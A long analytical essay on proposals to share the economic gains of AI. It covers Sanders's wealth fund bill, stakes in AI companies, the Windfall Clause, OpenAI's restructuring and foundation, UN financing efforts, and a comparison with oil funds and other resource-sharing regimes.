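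In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, 5 percent of the company would be worth $42.6 billion.

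That is about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 percent of that each year, each person would get $6. Even if all the companies behind Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave up 5 percent, the annual payment would be $103. The offer would cost existing shareholders much less than Sanders's plan, but it would not change most people's finances. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part.

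Donated shares would avoid one legal problem, since the government would not be taking them by force. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports that the administration would probably still need authority from Congress to hold them, unless it used a separate body linked to the government.

### What Anthropic has and hasn't proposed

Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund and says the company "has proposed" one. It quotes Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which collects nine groups of ideas, mostly from outside economists and policy researchers. The page says the ideas do not necessarily represent the company's positions, and it presents wealth funds as an option for scenarios with dramatic job losses. The bill therefore overstates Anthropic's support. It also overstates the support of Elon Musk,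 who favours federal cheques, not public ownership, in the statement it quotes.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) recommends investment accounts for individuals, starting with children, young adults and workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and eventually covering all working-age adults. Shares in AI companies could partly fund them. Like the shares in Anthropic's 2021 memo, the accounts would belong to individuals, not to a national fund. The framework does not specify how many shares the companies would contribute or whether they would have to.

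The framework lists wealth funds only among "candidate mechanisms" for a future in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and the company says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that case. This is a cautious position for a company that says it is willing to pay its fair share, because a fund started after mass unemployment would have missed much of the rise in share prices. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* reports that there had been no talks about a stake in Anthropic, but its source was unnamed and the company declined to comment.

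### The Trump administration's plans

President Trump took up the idea before Sanders introduced his bill. On 5 June he told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make the public partners in "this revolution". That morning David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI, had attacked Sanders's plan as nationalisation that would merge companies with the state.

The administration already owns stakes in many companies. In August 2025 it took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants the company had been promised. By July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government paid, according to Wilkins and Tucker (2026) in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. They count similar deals with more than two dozen companies. They favour public ownership but criticise how most of these deals were negotiated, one at a time and with little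 public debate.

According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, US officials have discussed putting shares in AI companies into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts that the government opens for children, or into a sovereign wealth fund. Trump had ordered plans for such a fund in 2025.

A sovereign wealth fund normally invests a surplus (Schena 2026), but the United States runs a large deficit. To buy AI shares, the government would have to borrow to invest in one of the riskiest parts of the stock market. This objection is weaker if the government gets the shares for free, although it could still use the income to reduce its debt instead of sending out cheques.

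By early December 2026, none of these plans was known to have produced a fund, and no AI company was known to have given shares to one. Sanders's bill appears to have gone no further than its introduction. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders will have to reintroduce it to revive it.

### Owning the companies and regulating them

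*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) supports the senator's aims but rejects his method. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who also co-wrote the AI Dividend, argue that a government that owned half of Nvidia would want the company to sell more chips. It would be tempted to weaken regulations, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI where it does more harm than good.

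This temptation could be strong. Based on the senator's figures, a safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent would cost the fund $700 billion and reduce the promised payment by $103 per person. Any politician who proposed such a rule would be accused of taking money from every family in the country.

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier say that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held its government back from acting on climate change. According to the British magazine Prospect, Norway still issues licences to drill in the Arctic. A closer parallel to AI is that Norway suspended its oil fund's ethics rules when they threatened the fund's largest technology holdings.

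But taxes can create this conflict too. More than half of the Norwegian state's petroleum income in 2025 came from taxes. The US government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits, so it has a financial interest in AI companies whether it owns them or not. A state that taxed AI heavily to pay for popular cheques would also be reluctant to shrink the industry.

The senator's bill also tries to limit the conflict by giving the commission goals other than profit. Wilkins and Tucker argue that public shareholders can influence decisions that regulation does not reach, and point to Volkswagen and Renault, where public stakes have helped keep jobs in the companies' home countries. Giving the commission other goals may work for the commissioners, but it does not address the conflict for members of Congress, who would decide on safety laws while answering to voters waiting for their payments.

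A small stake may be the worst option, because it would give the government a reason to favour the company without enough votes to change what it does. Prospect suggests that Altman could regard 5 percent of OpenAI as a cheap way to buy protection from regulation.

### Bailouts and coordination

AI companies are spending and losing enormous sums, and Lichtenberg calls a public stake in them "a bailout in a blazer". That criticism doesn't fit plans in which the government gets its shares free, because no public money reaches the companies. A better objection is that the government would find it harder to let a company fail if every American owned part of it.

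Sanders's bill bars the fund from rescuing insolvent companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money. Refusing to take shares would not protect against bailouts either, since the government rescued banks in 2008 without having owned them first. The bill's charge on new shares seems more dangerous, because it would push companies without profits to borrow.

The American Action Forum worries more about competition, because the same commission would choose directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business and give them all the same goals. American law restricts the same person or firm from having directors on competing boards, but the think tank goes too far in saying that common ownership of this kind is generally illegal, since index funds own shares in most large rivals.

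The bill bars the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates rivals' competitive conduct, or has that effect. This rule conflicts with one of the bill's main purposes, because Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. If the commission used its votes to make two rival developers delay their next models, it would probably be coordinating them, but if it slowed only one, the other would take its customers. An ordinary safety law that applied to every developer would avoid the problem.

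### Flight abroad and the Constitution

A company might try to escape the bill by letting a foreign firm take it over. The bill would still treat the buyer as American if the company's old shareholders owned more than half of the buyer, or if the buyer's managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income were there. A buyer with substantial business in its own country would be exempt.

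These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to move its legal home to Ireland, but they would do much less to stop engineers from starting their next company in London or Toronto. The United States would still have customers and data centres that matter to any AI company, but investors could avoid losing half of a new firm by basing it abroad from the start.

Courts might strike down the plan. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Sanders's bill describes the transfer as an excise tax, because Congress doesn't have to compensate people for taxing them. A post on the legal blog Volokh Conspiracy, which Wilkins and Tucker link to, still calls the plan unconstitutional expropriation.

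Opponents could cite a 2015 Supreme Court case about a federal programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year. The Court ruled that this was a taking. Supporters could reply that the raisin programme was not a tax, and that in 1911 the Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation. But companies paid that excise in money, based on their income, and a demand for half of a company's voting shares looks more like the demand for part of the raisin crop.

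The commission is legally vulnerable because the Supreme Court has cut back the protection that members of independent agencies have from dismissal. If a president could replace the commissioners at will, the White House would gain enormous influence over AI companies, and the limits on party membership would do little to prevent this.

### Taxes and a public model instead

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would pursue the senator's two aims separately. To share the money, they favour taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use, or a charge on tokens. To influence the technology, they want an "AI Public Option", models that public institutions build and run. Private companies would have to match or beat these models to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model from Swiss universities and public researchers, trained on a public supercomputer.

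Separating the aims makes sense. A tax brings in cash without requiring anyone to sell shares or wait for dividends, and it doesn't put officials on company boards. But an energy tax is a poor way to capture gains. A developer that was losing money would pay as much per kilowatt-hour as a profitable one, and customers would bear part of the cost, as they would with the AI Dividend. A tax on economic rent would work better, though rent is hard to measure. Shares also have one advantage over taxes, because they rise in value long before a growing company reports a profit.

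Nathan Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus does not seriously compete with the best commercial models. They praise its openness and respect for copyright, which may be enough for a school or a government office. But Apertus would put little pressure on OpenAI's prices for difficult programming work. A public model strong enough to do that would need far more computing power and the funding to pay for it.

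### What the 69 percent supported

According to July 2026 headlines such as Stanciuc's (2026) *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, nearly seven in ten Americans want AI companies to hand over half of their stock. The figure comes from the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) by Verasight, a polling company. Verasight questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June and published the results without naming an outside sponsor.

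Half of the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed a law to make AI companies give 50 percent of their shares to "a fund owned by the American public". In this group, 21 percent supported the proposal strongly and 48 percent somewhat. The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and total support was 64 percent. Each half had a margin of error of about four points, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger among Republicans, whose support was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it (Verasight, *What do Americans from both parties agree on*, 2026).

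The question did not mention that the companies would receive nothing in return, that the government would vote the shares, or that pension savings would lose value. It also had no "not sure" option, which a third or more of respondents chose on other questions in the survey that offered it. The interviews began on the day Sanders introduced the bill, so few respondents can have known what was in it.

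Different wording has produced very different results. In an August 2025 poll by Napolitan News Service (2025), only 23 percent of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, while 56 percent disapproved. When the same poll asked about the government's stake in Intel, 43 percent were in favour and 38 percent against. A CNBC poll in July 2026 also found voters wary of government ownership, according to Opinion Today (2026). Americans seem to like the idea of a publicly owned fund much more than government ownership of companies, although Sanders's bill would create both.

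## Sharing AI's gains across borders

Sanders's fund would pay only people in the United States, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population. AI models learn from material from all over the world, but most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments can tax most of their profits. A Kenyan who spent years writing Swahili Wikipedia articles can't vote in either country and has no claim on the budget of either.

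### Who collects and who keeps

The case for sharing the gains nationally is mostly practical. A government can demand a company's accounts, seize its property if it doesn't pay, and find residents to send them money. No international body can do all of this. The International Seabed Authority was set up to collect royalties for everyone but has yet to receive any. Voters may also notice if money disappears from a national scheme. And American taxpayers can fairly say that they funded much of the university research behind AI.

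These are good reasons for states to collect the money, but weaker reasons for them to keep all of it. Governments already tax their citizens to pay for vaccines and food aid abroad. National sharing also leaves out many people whose jobs are at risk. If a chatbot built in California replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, the United States can tax the profit even though the job was lost in the Philippines.

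The $350 billion a year that Sanders's office hopes for would give each American $1,029. Divided among everyone on earth, it would come to about $43 each. That is two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day, so worldwide sharing would do far more for the poor. But each American would receive $986 a year less than under the national plan, and Congress seems unlikely to vote for that.

Other countries could tax what AI companies sell within their borders, but a powerful government may object. Canada passed a 3 percent tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users, then dropped it in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A poorer country would have less bargaining power than Canada. It would also have less to tax, since the tax raises the most where people spend the most on AI.

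### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could commit to sending money abroad without a vote in Congress. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that they promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity, and that they do so before any of them has a serious prospect of earning that much. Profits would count as extremely large if a company could not earn them without a breakthrough that transforms the economy.

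The size of the donation depends on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its bracket. In the proposal's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket donated | Profit in this bracket | Donation |
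|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10 percent of its profit, or about $49 per person in a world of 10 billion people.

The clause would raise very little at today's profits. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. If it earned $200 billion, it would owe $800 million, or about ten cents per person on earth. The 20 percent rate would apply only to profits above $1.2 trillion.

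The brackets apply to each company separately, so the clause would also collect much less if several companies shared the windfall. Suppose five companies earned $1 trillion each in the 2060 example. Each would owe 1 percent of $732 billion, so together they would donate $36.6 billion, less than a thirteenth of what one company would owe on the same total profit. Counting affiliated companies together, as Sanders's bill does, would stop a company from getting the same result by splitting itself up, but the clause would still collect little from an industry with several large winners.

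O'Keefe and colleagues chose a high threshold partly to keep the expected cost of signing the promise low. They assume that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching the profits in the example and would then owe the same amount every year forever. Discounting future payments at about 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million in 2019. That is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave in 2015. Discounting at exactly 10 percent gives a cost closer to $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

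### Whether the promise would bind

The low expected cost also matters legally, because American courts judge directors' decisions by what they knew at the time. Courts also let directors make charitable gifts despite their duty to the company. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Those options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay for the head of a company then worth about $100 million.

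This is a good argument that a company may sign, but it is much less certain that the company would still pay decades later. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company might exploit loopholes, use clever accounting or break its word. It is also unclear who would sue. If a company promises money to "humanity", no particular person can show that they are owed it, so the contract would need to name an organisation with the right and the funds to go to court.

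A signatory would also be at a disadvantage against rivals that never signed, the same problem Anthropic's 2021 memo faced. The proposal sets the rates low partly to limit this disadvantage. No leading AI company is known to have signed the clause.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall, but argue that the clause requires persuading only a few companies, rather than political majorities, and that the money can cross borders. Both are real advantages, but the first depends on companies keeping their promise even as the sums they owe, and the importance of paying them, grow.

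### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a similar promise and later withdrew it. When the non-profit OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors, and everything above the limits would go to the non-profit.

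OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that this removed the cap on investors' returns. Investors now hold ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, while Microsoft held roughly 27 percent and employees and other investors 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

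As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion with a cap of 100 times, so that the first $1 trillion the company paid out went to them and the rest to the non-profit. If the company paid out $500 billion in total, the non-profit would get nothing under the cap but $130 billion with a 26 percent stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the non-profit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion with the stake, plus whatever the warrant added. The non-profit would get the same amount under either arrangement if the total were about $1.35 trillion. It therefore gave up most of what it would have received from a very large payout, which might never have come, in return for a share of smaller ones.

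In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the non-profit lost a huge amount and doubts that the company would honour the warrant. "Theft" is too strong for a deal that two attorneys general had negotiated over. But the foundation is now worse off in the extreme case, which is the case the cap was meant for.

The pressure to remove the cap came partly from investors. According to eWeek, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if the restructuring had not gone ahead. A signatory to the Windfall Clause would probably face the same pressure, because investors have much more reason to object to a cap once huge profits seem possible. The people who would have benefited from the cap had no vote on its removal. The attorneys general could act for the public, but their job is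 to enforce state charity law, which doesn't include representing people in countries such as Kenya.

### What the foundation holds and spends

The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. It held $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. These figures come from a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, whose report is quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

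The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Of this, $40.5 million went to 208 community groups in the first round of its People-First AI Fund. All the groups were in the United States, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

The OpenAI Foundation's spending has since grown. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, the board's chair, announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). The money is for disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and testing models for safety. Part of it counts towards an earlier $25 billion commitment. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

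One billion dollars is 0.6 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not classed as a private foundation. It does have a practical reason to spend slowly, because most of its wealth is on paper (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*). Turning that wealth into cash may soon be easier, because OpenAI filed confidentially in June for a possible stock market listing (ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026)). The foundation could sell shares without losing control of the company, since it appoints the directors through special rights.

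The foundation's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, and some of its work could do that. A treatment for Alzheimer's would help patients in every country that could afford it, and Taylor also promises open health data that researchers anywhere can use. But nobody outside the foundation has a right to its money or a say in how it is spent. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asked whether the organization was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". When OpenAI restructured, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board.

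### Which part of AI could be common heritage

Making AI part of the common heritage of humankind would turn such gifts into obligations. No treaty does this, but UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has used similar language about information. Its 1997 declaration on the human genome calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense" and states that it should not be a source of financial gain in its natural state. The declaration is not binding, and American companies kept patents on isolated human genes until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2013. A 2003 UNESCO charter also describes digital texts, databases and web pages as a common heritage, but it covers their preservation and does not require anyone to pay.

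Any proposal for AI would have to specify what is common, because AI depends on several things that are owned and controlled in different ways.

| What would be common | What this would require | Who might run it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Open collections that anyone may use | Libraries and archives under shared rules | Living authors own much of the material |
| Models | Developers release them, or public institutions train their own | An international laboratory or a public registry | Companies may not pay to build what they can't keep |
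| Computing power | Data centres reserve time for poorer countries | Regional computing centres | The chips are scarce and stand on national territory |
| Revenue | States or companies pay into a worldwide fund | A UN fund or a development bank | The United States and China would have to agree |

Declaring the data common heritage would probably achieve the least. AI companies already use public text freely, so the declaration would give them nothing new to pay for. It could also hurt the communities it is meant to help. Te Hiku Media was able to refuse a foreign buyer because it controlled its Māori recordings. It could not have refused if everyone had an equal right to them.

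Sharing revenue is the most useful option because it doesn't require anyone to take over the data or the models. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the distribution of profits as a separate goal, partly to prevent a wider gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag. But AI companies and their governments have the most reason to resist sharing revenue.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a milder plan that avoids ownership. It would link regional centres, shared computing power, datasets in many languages, and a voluntary trust fund or system of credits. Governments could agree to this much more easily than to a treaty on common heritage, though mainly because nobody would have to contribute.

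### Open models as digital public goods

An open model can be shared across borders without a treaty or a fund, since a hospital in Malawi can download the same model as a hospital in Boston. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members promised to develop open AI models and open data that benefit society as a whole.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed group founded in 2019, keeps a registry of open software, data and other material that meets its standard. Among other requirements, a product must be openly licensed, protect privacy, be designed to do no harm, and help with the UN's development goals. The registry opened to AI systems in May 2025 (Mirón Torres, 2025, *AI systems as digital public goods*).

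A year later, almost no AI systems had qualified. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem for United Nations University. In the foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that "not a single AI system has been formally recognized" under the standard, while the executive summary says "very few" have. On 8 July 2026, two weeks after the study came out, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed three AI systems among 243 products. The rector's statement may have been out of date, since the study describes a few submissions as still under tentative review in late 2025.

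The main obstacle is the alliance's requirement that developers publish their training data along with the code and the model. This rules out most well-known open models, including DeepSeek's. Stinckwich and colleagues would instead describe how open each part of a system is, and allow controlled access to sensitive data. Under their approach, a model trained on confidential medical records might qualify even if those records stayed private.

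Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, defend the stricter rule on behalf of the alliance. They argue that outsiders need the training data to judge whether a system is useful, independent of one supplier and safe. They concede that the rule excludes some useful systems, and the alliance is reviewing it. A strict rule makes sense for a label that governments are supposed to trust. But the lack of approved systems is a bad measure of what people in poorer countries can use, because the hospital in Malawi can download DeepSeek's model whether or not it is on the registry.

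The hospital may lack the hardware to run the model, staff who can adapt it, and a model that works well in Chichewa. Stinckwich and colleagues found that people in countries less prepared for AI cared more about free access, local languages and training. Their survey had only 37 respondents, so it can't show how widespread these views are. The practical point is hard to dispute, though, because even free software needs a computer, and a large model needs a very expensive one. The alliance favours smaller models built for particular tasks, which cost much less to run.

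### The UN's $3 billion target

So far, the UN has mostly made plans for raising money to pay for computers and training. An advisory body recommended a Global Fund on AI in 2024. Governments then asked the secretary-general for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a request that excluded compulsory charges from the start.

The secretary-general's report followed in 2025. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists some of the possibilities:

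- bonds that raise money now against donors' promises to pay later;
- debt relief for countries that agree to spend the savings on AI skills and equipment;
- joint financing with development banks or private companies;
- grants that depend on measurable results.

Bonds can only bring forward money that donors have already promised. Debt relief could be worth more to a heavily indebted country, but it would commit the savings to AI, and the government might prefer to spend them on clinics.

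At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund and said this was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News (2026)). It is also less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world. Guterres said that spreading AI would benefit everyone, "including the businesses building AI". He is probably right, since people who learn to use AI with the fund's help may become paying customers. That makes it easier to persuade companies to contribute, but part of their contribution would be an investment in their own market.

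By early December 2026, no government or company was known to have pledged money towards the $3 billion. The UN has a smaller Digital Cooperation Fund, launched in 2023. Donors had committed $8.6 million to it by March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The donors include Germany, Italy, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation, but no AI company. The fund also has to pay for open-source software and other digital projects, and much of the AI work it has supported consists of meetings and negotiations.

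One result is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries. In their summary, the co-chairs stressed that developing countries need the capacity to build and govern AI as well as access to it, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Digital Cooperation Fund's role was to raise money for plane tickets so that a limited number of people from developing countries could attend.

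## Why some sharing arrangements paid out and others stalled

The UN's proposed AI fund has no known pledges, while Norway's oil fund covers about a quarter of the national budget. The table compares the nine cases by who pays, what the payment is based on, who receives it, who decides, and what stops a payer from leaving. Three cases have more than one row because they combine arrangements with different results. For AI cases with several versions, the table shows the main one.

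| Arrangement | Who pays | Payment base | Who receives | Who decides | What stops a payer from leaving | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed | Mining companies | Value of metal, at a rate still under negotiation | States or a common fund | A 36-member council, by consensus | Little, since American law offers another permit | Nothing |
| Antarctic Treaty | Nobody | None | Anyone who can use the research | States with research programmes, by consensus | No charge to escape | Data, but no money |
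| Moon Agreement | Not settled | Not settled | The parties | A regime that does not exist yet | Nothing | Nothing |
| Seed treaty | Companies that restrict new varieties | 0.77% of a variety's sales | Farming projects in developing countries | Member states | A contract, but only for those who take samples | Very little from companies |
| Influenza framework | Vaccine makers and similar firms | A fixed total, divided by sales | Laboratories and disease surveillance | WHO member states | Their need for virus samples | Over $200 million |
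| Cali Fund | Large users of genetic sequences | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | Indigenous peoples, local communities and states | Member states | Nothing | $7,085 |
| Alaska | Oil companies | Royalties and lease payments | Nearly every resident, equally | The state legislature | The oil can't move | $1,000 each in 2026, plus $200 for energy |
| Norway | Oil companies | Profit, plus income from state-owned stakes | The public, through the budget | Parliament | The oil can't move | About a quarter of the budget each year |
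| AI Dividend | AI companies | Words generated | US residents, equally | Congress | Access to American customers | Nothing |
| Payments for training data | AI developers | Works copied, or a negotiated price | Copyright owners, and some authors | Courts and the contracting parties | Copyright, where it covers the use | A $1.5 billion settlement and $677 million in disclosed deals, not all paid yet |
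| Wikimedia Enterprise | Search and AI companies | Price of the service | The Wikimedia Foundation | The foundation | Convenience | $8.3 million in 2024–25 |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Large AI companies | Half of their shares | People in the United States | Congress and a commission | American customers and rules against moving abroad | Nothing |
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | Profit above 0.1% of world output | Humanity | The signatories | A promise | Nothing |

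The AI Dividend, Sanders's fund and the Windfall Clause have paid nothing because nobody has adopted them. We can't tell from this what they would pay if adopted, so any explanation of why some arrangements paid out and others stalled has to rest on the other ten rows of the table.

### Six explanations

Whether an arrangement paid out seems to depend more on control over something the payer needs than on ownership of the resource. Alaska and Norway had the rights to their oil before companies found the big fields, and both collected. Under a treaty that most countries have joined, only the International Seabed Authority may license deep-seabed mining, yet it has never received a royalty. Wikimedia, by contrast, earns money from text that anyone may copy, because it controls a fast, clean supply of that text. The WHO's network likewise controlled the delivery of virus samples without owning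 any virus.

Whether there was already income to share only partly explains which arrangements paid out. The seabed and Moon arrangements have had no mining proceeds to divide, but the Cali Fund stalled even though its rules cover some of the most profitable industries in the world. Existing income can even hinder sharing, because it gives companies something to defend and the money to lobby with.

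The option to hold out limits the price of a shared resource but doesn't always prevent payment. Every AI company can take Wikipedia's text for free, yet some pay Wikimedia because processing it themselves would be more trouble. Holdouts are often blamed for stalled arrangements, and the seabed and Moon treaties both have them. But they can't explain why the seabed has paid nothing so far, since no company has mined commercially outside the treaty under American law either. The Antarctic Treaty also shows that including the states able to exploit a resource doesn't produce money by itself.

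Compulsory arrangements have done better than voluntary ones. Every arrangement listed in the table at more than $100 million rests on a law, a court case or a binding contract. The OpenAI Foundation, which is not in the table, is a partial exception because it has paid out several hundred million dollars in grants but sets the amount itself. Compulsion alone is not enough, however, since most companies can avoid triggering the seed treaty's compulsory payment.

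How easily the payment base can be measured explains the least about which arrangements paid out. The Cali Fund asks for 0.1 percent of revenue, which is very easy to calculate, but simplicity helps very little when payment is optional, and almost nobody has paid. Norway chose profit, which companies can hide or shift abroad, and then set up a public board to price the oil. A state that can compel payment also has the means to measure a difficult base.

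The last explanation is that payments survive when the people who receive them defend them politically. Alaska's legislators created the dividend partly for this reason, and the legislature left its formula alone for more than thirty years. Norway counts against this explanation, because it sends no cheques and has mostly kept to its spending rule since 2001. So does Alaska's later history. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by half, even though nearly every voter received it. Those voters also used the schools and roads that the money could pay for, and many of them didn't want an income tax. A large group of recipients can easily be divided when protecting the payment means giving up something else.

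None of the six is enough alone, but in all the rows with substantial payments, the payer would have lost more by refusing than by paying. An oil company would have lost the field, a vaccine maker its samples, and Anthropic possibly the whole company at trial. Wikimedia's customers would lose only some convenience, so they pay less, and a drug company that ignores the Cali Fund loses nothing.

### How much nine cases can prove

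This pattern came from looking at the results first, so its good fit is weak evidence that it is right. It would need to predict new cases, and there are too few existing ones to test it properly. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, so with ten arrangements in operation, at least 54 combinations have no example.

The features also tend to occur together. Alaska and Norway both controlled the resource, made payment compulsory and dealt with companies that couldn't take the oil elsewhere, so comparing them can't show which feature mattered most. The cases aren't fully independent either. The Moon Agreement's central principle came from the seabed negotiations, and the rules for seeds, viruses and genetic sequences grew out of the same argument about who owns genetic resources.

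Alaska and Norway are famous because their funds lasted. Nauru also controlled a resource that couldn't move and collected a fortune from it, but then lost nearly all of the money. In a larger sample of mineral-rich countries, control of the resource would probably look less effective, at least at getting lasting benefits to the public.

A few cases can disprove strong claims. The Cali Fund alone shows that existing income and a simple base do not guarantee payment. Estimating how much each feature raises the chance of payment would take many more cases.

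The best causal evidence comes from one case that changed over time. For decades laboratories gave influenza viruses to the WHO's network for free, and the companies' annual payments began only after Indonesia had withheld its samples. The network and the industry were largely the same before and after, which makes it much easier to attribute the payments to the threat of losing samples. The 2009 pandemic is another possible cause, because it came between Indonesia's refusal and the first payments and gave everyone a reason to take preparation more seriously.

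### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

Elinor Ostrom had more cases to work with. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had shared a resource successfully for generations, including Swiss villages with common pastures and Spanish farmers with common irrigation canals, and others whose arrangements had failed. She found eight conditions typical of the lasting ones:

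1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in line with what they contribute.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. The users, or monitors who answer to them, watch the resource and one another.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
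7. The government lets the users organise themselves.
8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation, from the single canal to the whole river.

Ostrom's list accounts for these three cases quite well. The influenza framework meets several of its conditions. Its users have signed contracts, are few enough to monitor, and pay according to their sales. The Antarctic Treaty has clear membership, joint decisions and a right to inspect any station at any time, though it has no real penalties. Anybody can use the sequences covered by the Cali Fund, nobody knows who most of the users are, and refusing to pay has no consequences.

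Norway doesn't fit Ostrom's conditions, because oil companies there pay under rules that parliament writes and officials enforce, with no self-governing community of users. Ostrom wanted to know how people can look after a resource without selling it off or handing it to the state, so her conditions are a better check on voluntary arrangements than on taxes.

They also come from small places and from resources that can run out. The groups she studied had between about 50 and 15,000 members, who depended heavily on the resource. A farmer who takes too much water leaves a neighbour's field dry, so the neighbour has a strong reason to keep watch. Other readers of a web page have no such reason, because they lose nothing when an AI developer copies it.

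Ostrom's conditions apply much better to servers and editors' time, which can run out. Wikimedia can identify many of its heaviest users, charge them for a special data feed, and slow down scrapers that cause trouble. Slowing them down is the sort of mild first penalty Ostrom had in mind. These measures could help keep Wikipedia running, but they give the public no claim on the profits of the companies that train on it.

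### How AI compares with oil, minerals and sequences

Public text, like genetic sequences, is easy to copy and nearly impossible to trace into a product. A powerful country could shelter AI companies from any international scheme, just as one could shelter seabed mining companies. As with oil, a few companies already take in a great deal of money from AI. This makes collection much easier than it is for the Cali Fund, which has to persuade companies across several industries, although large companies can also lobby harder.

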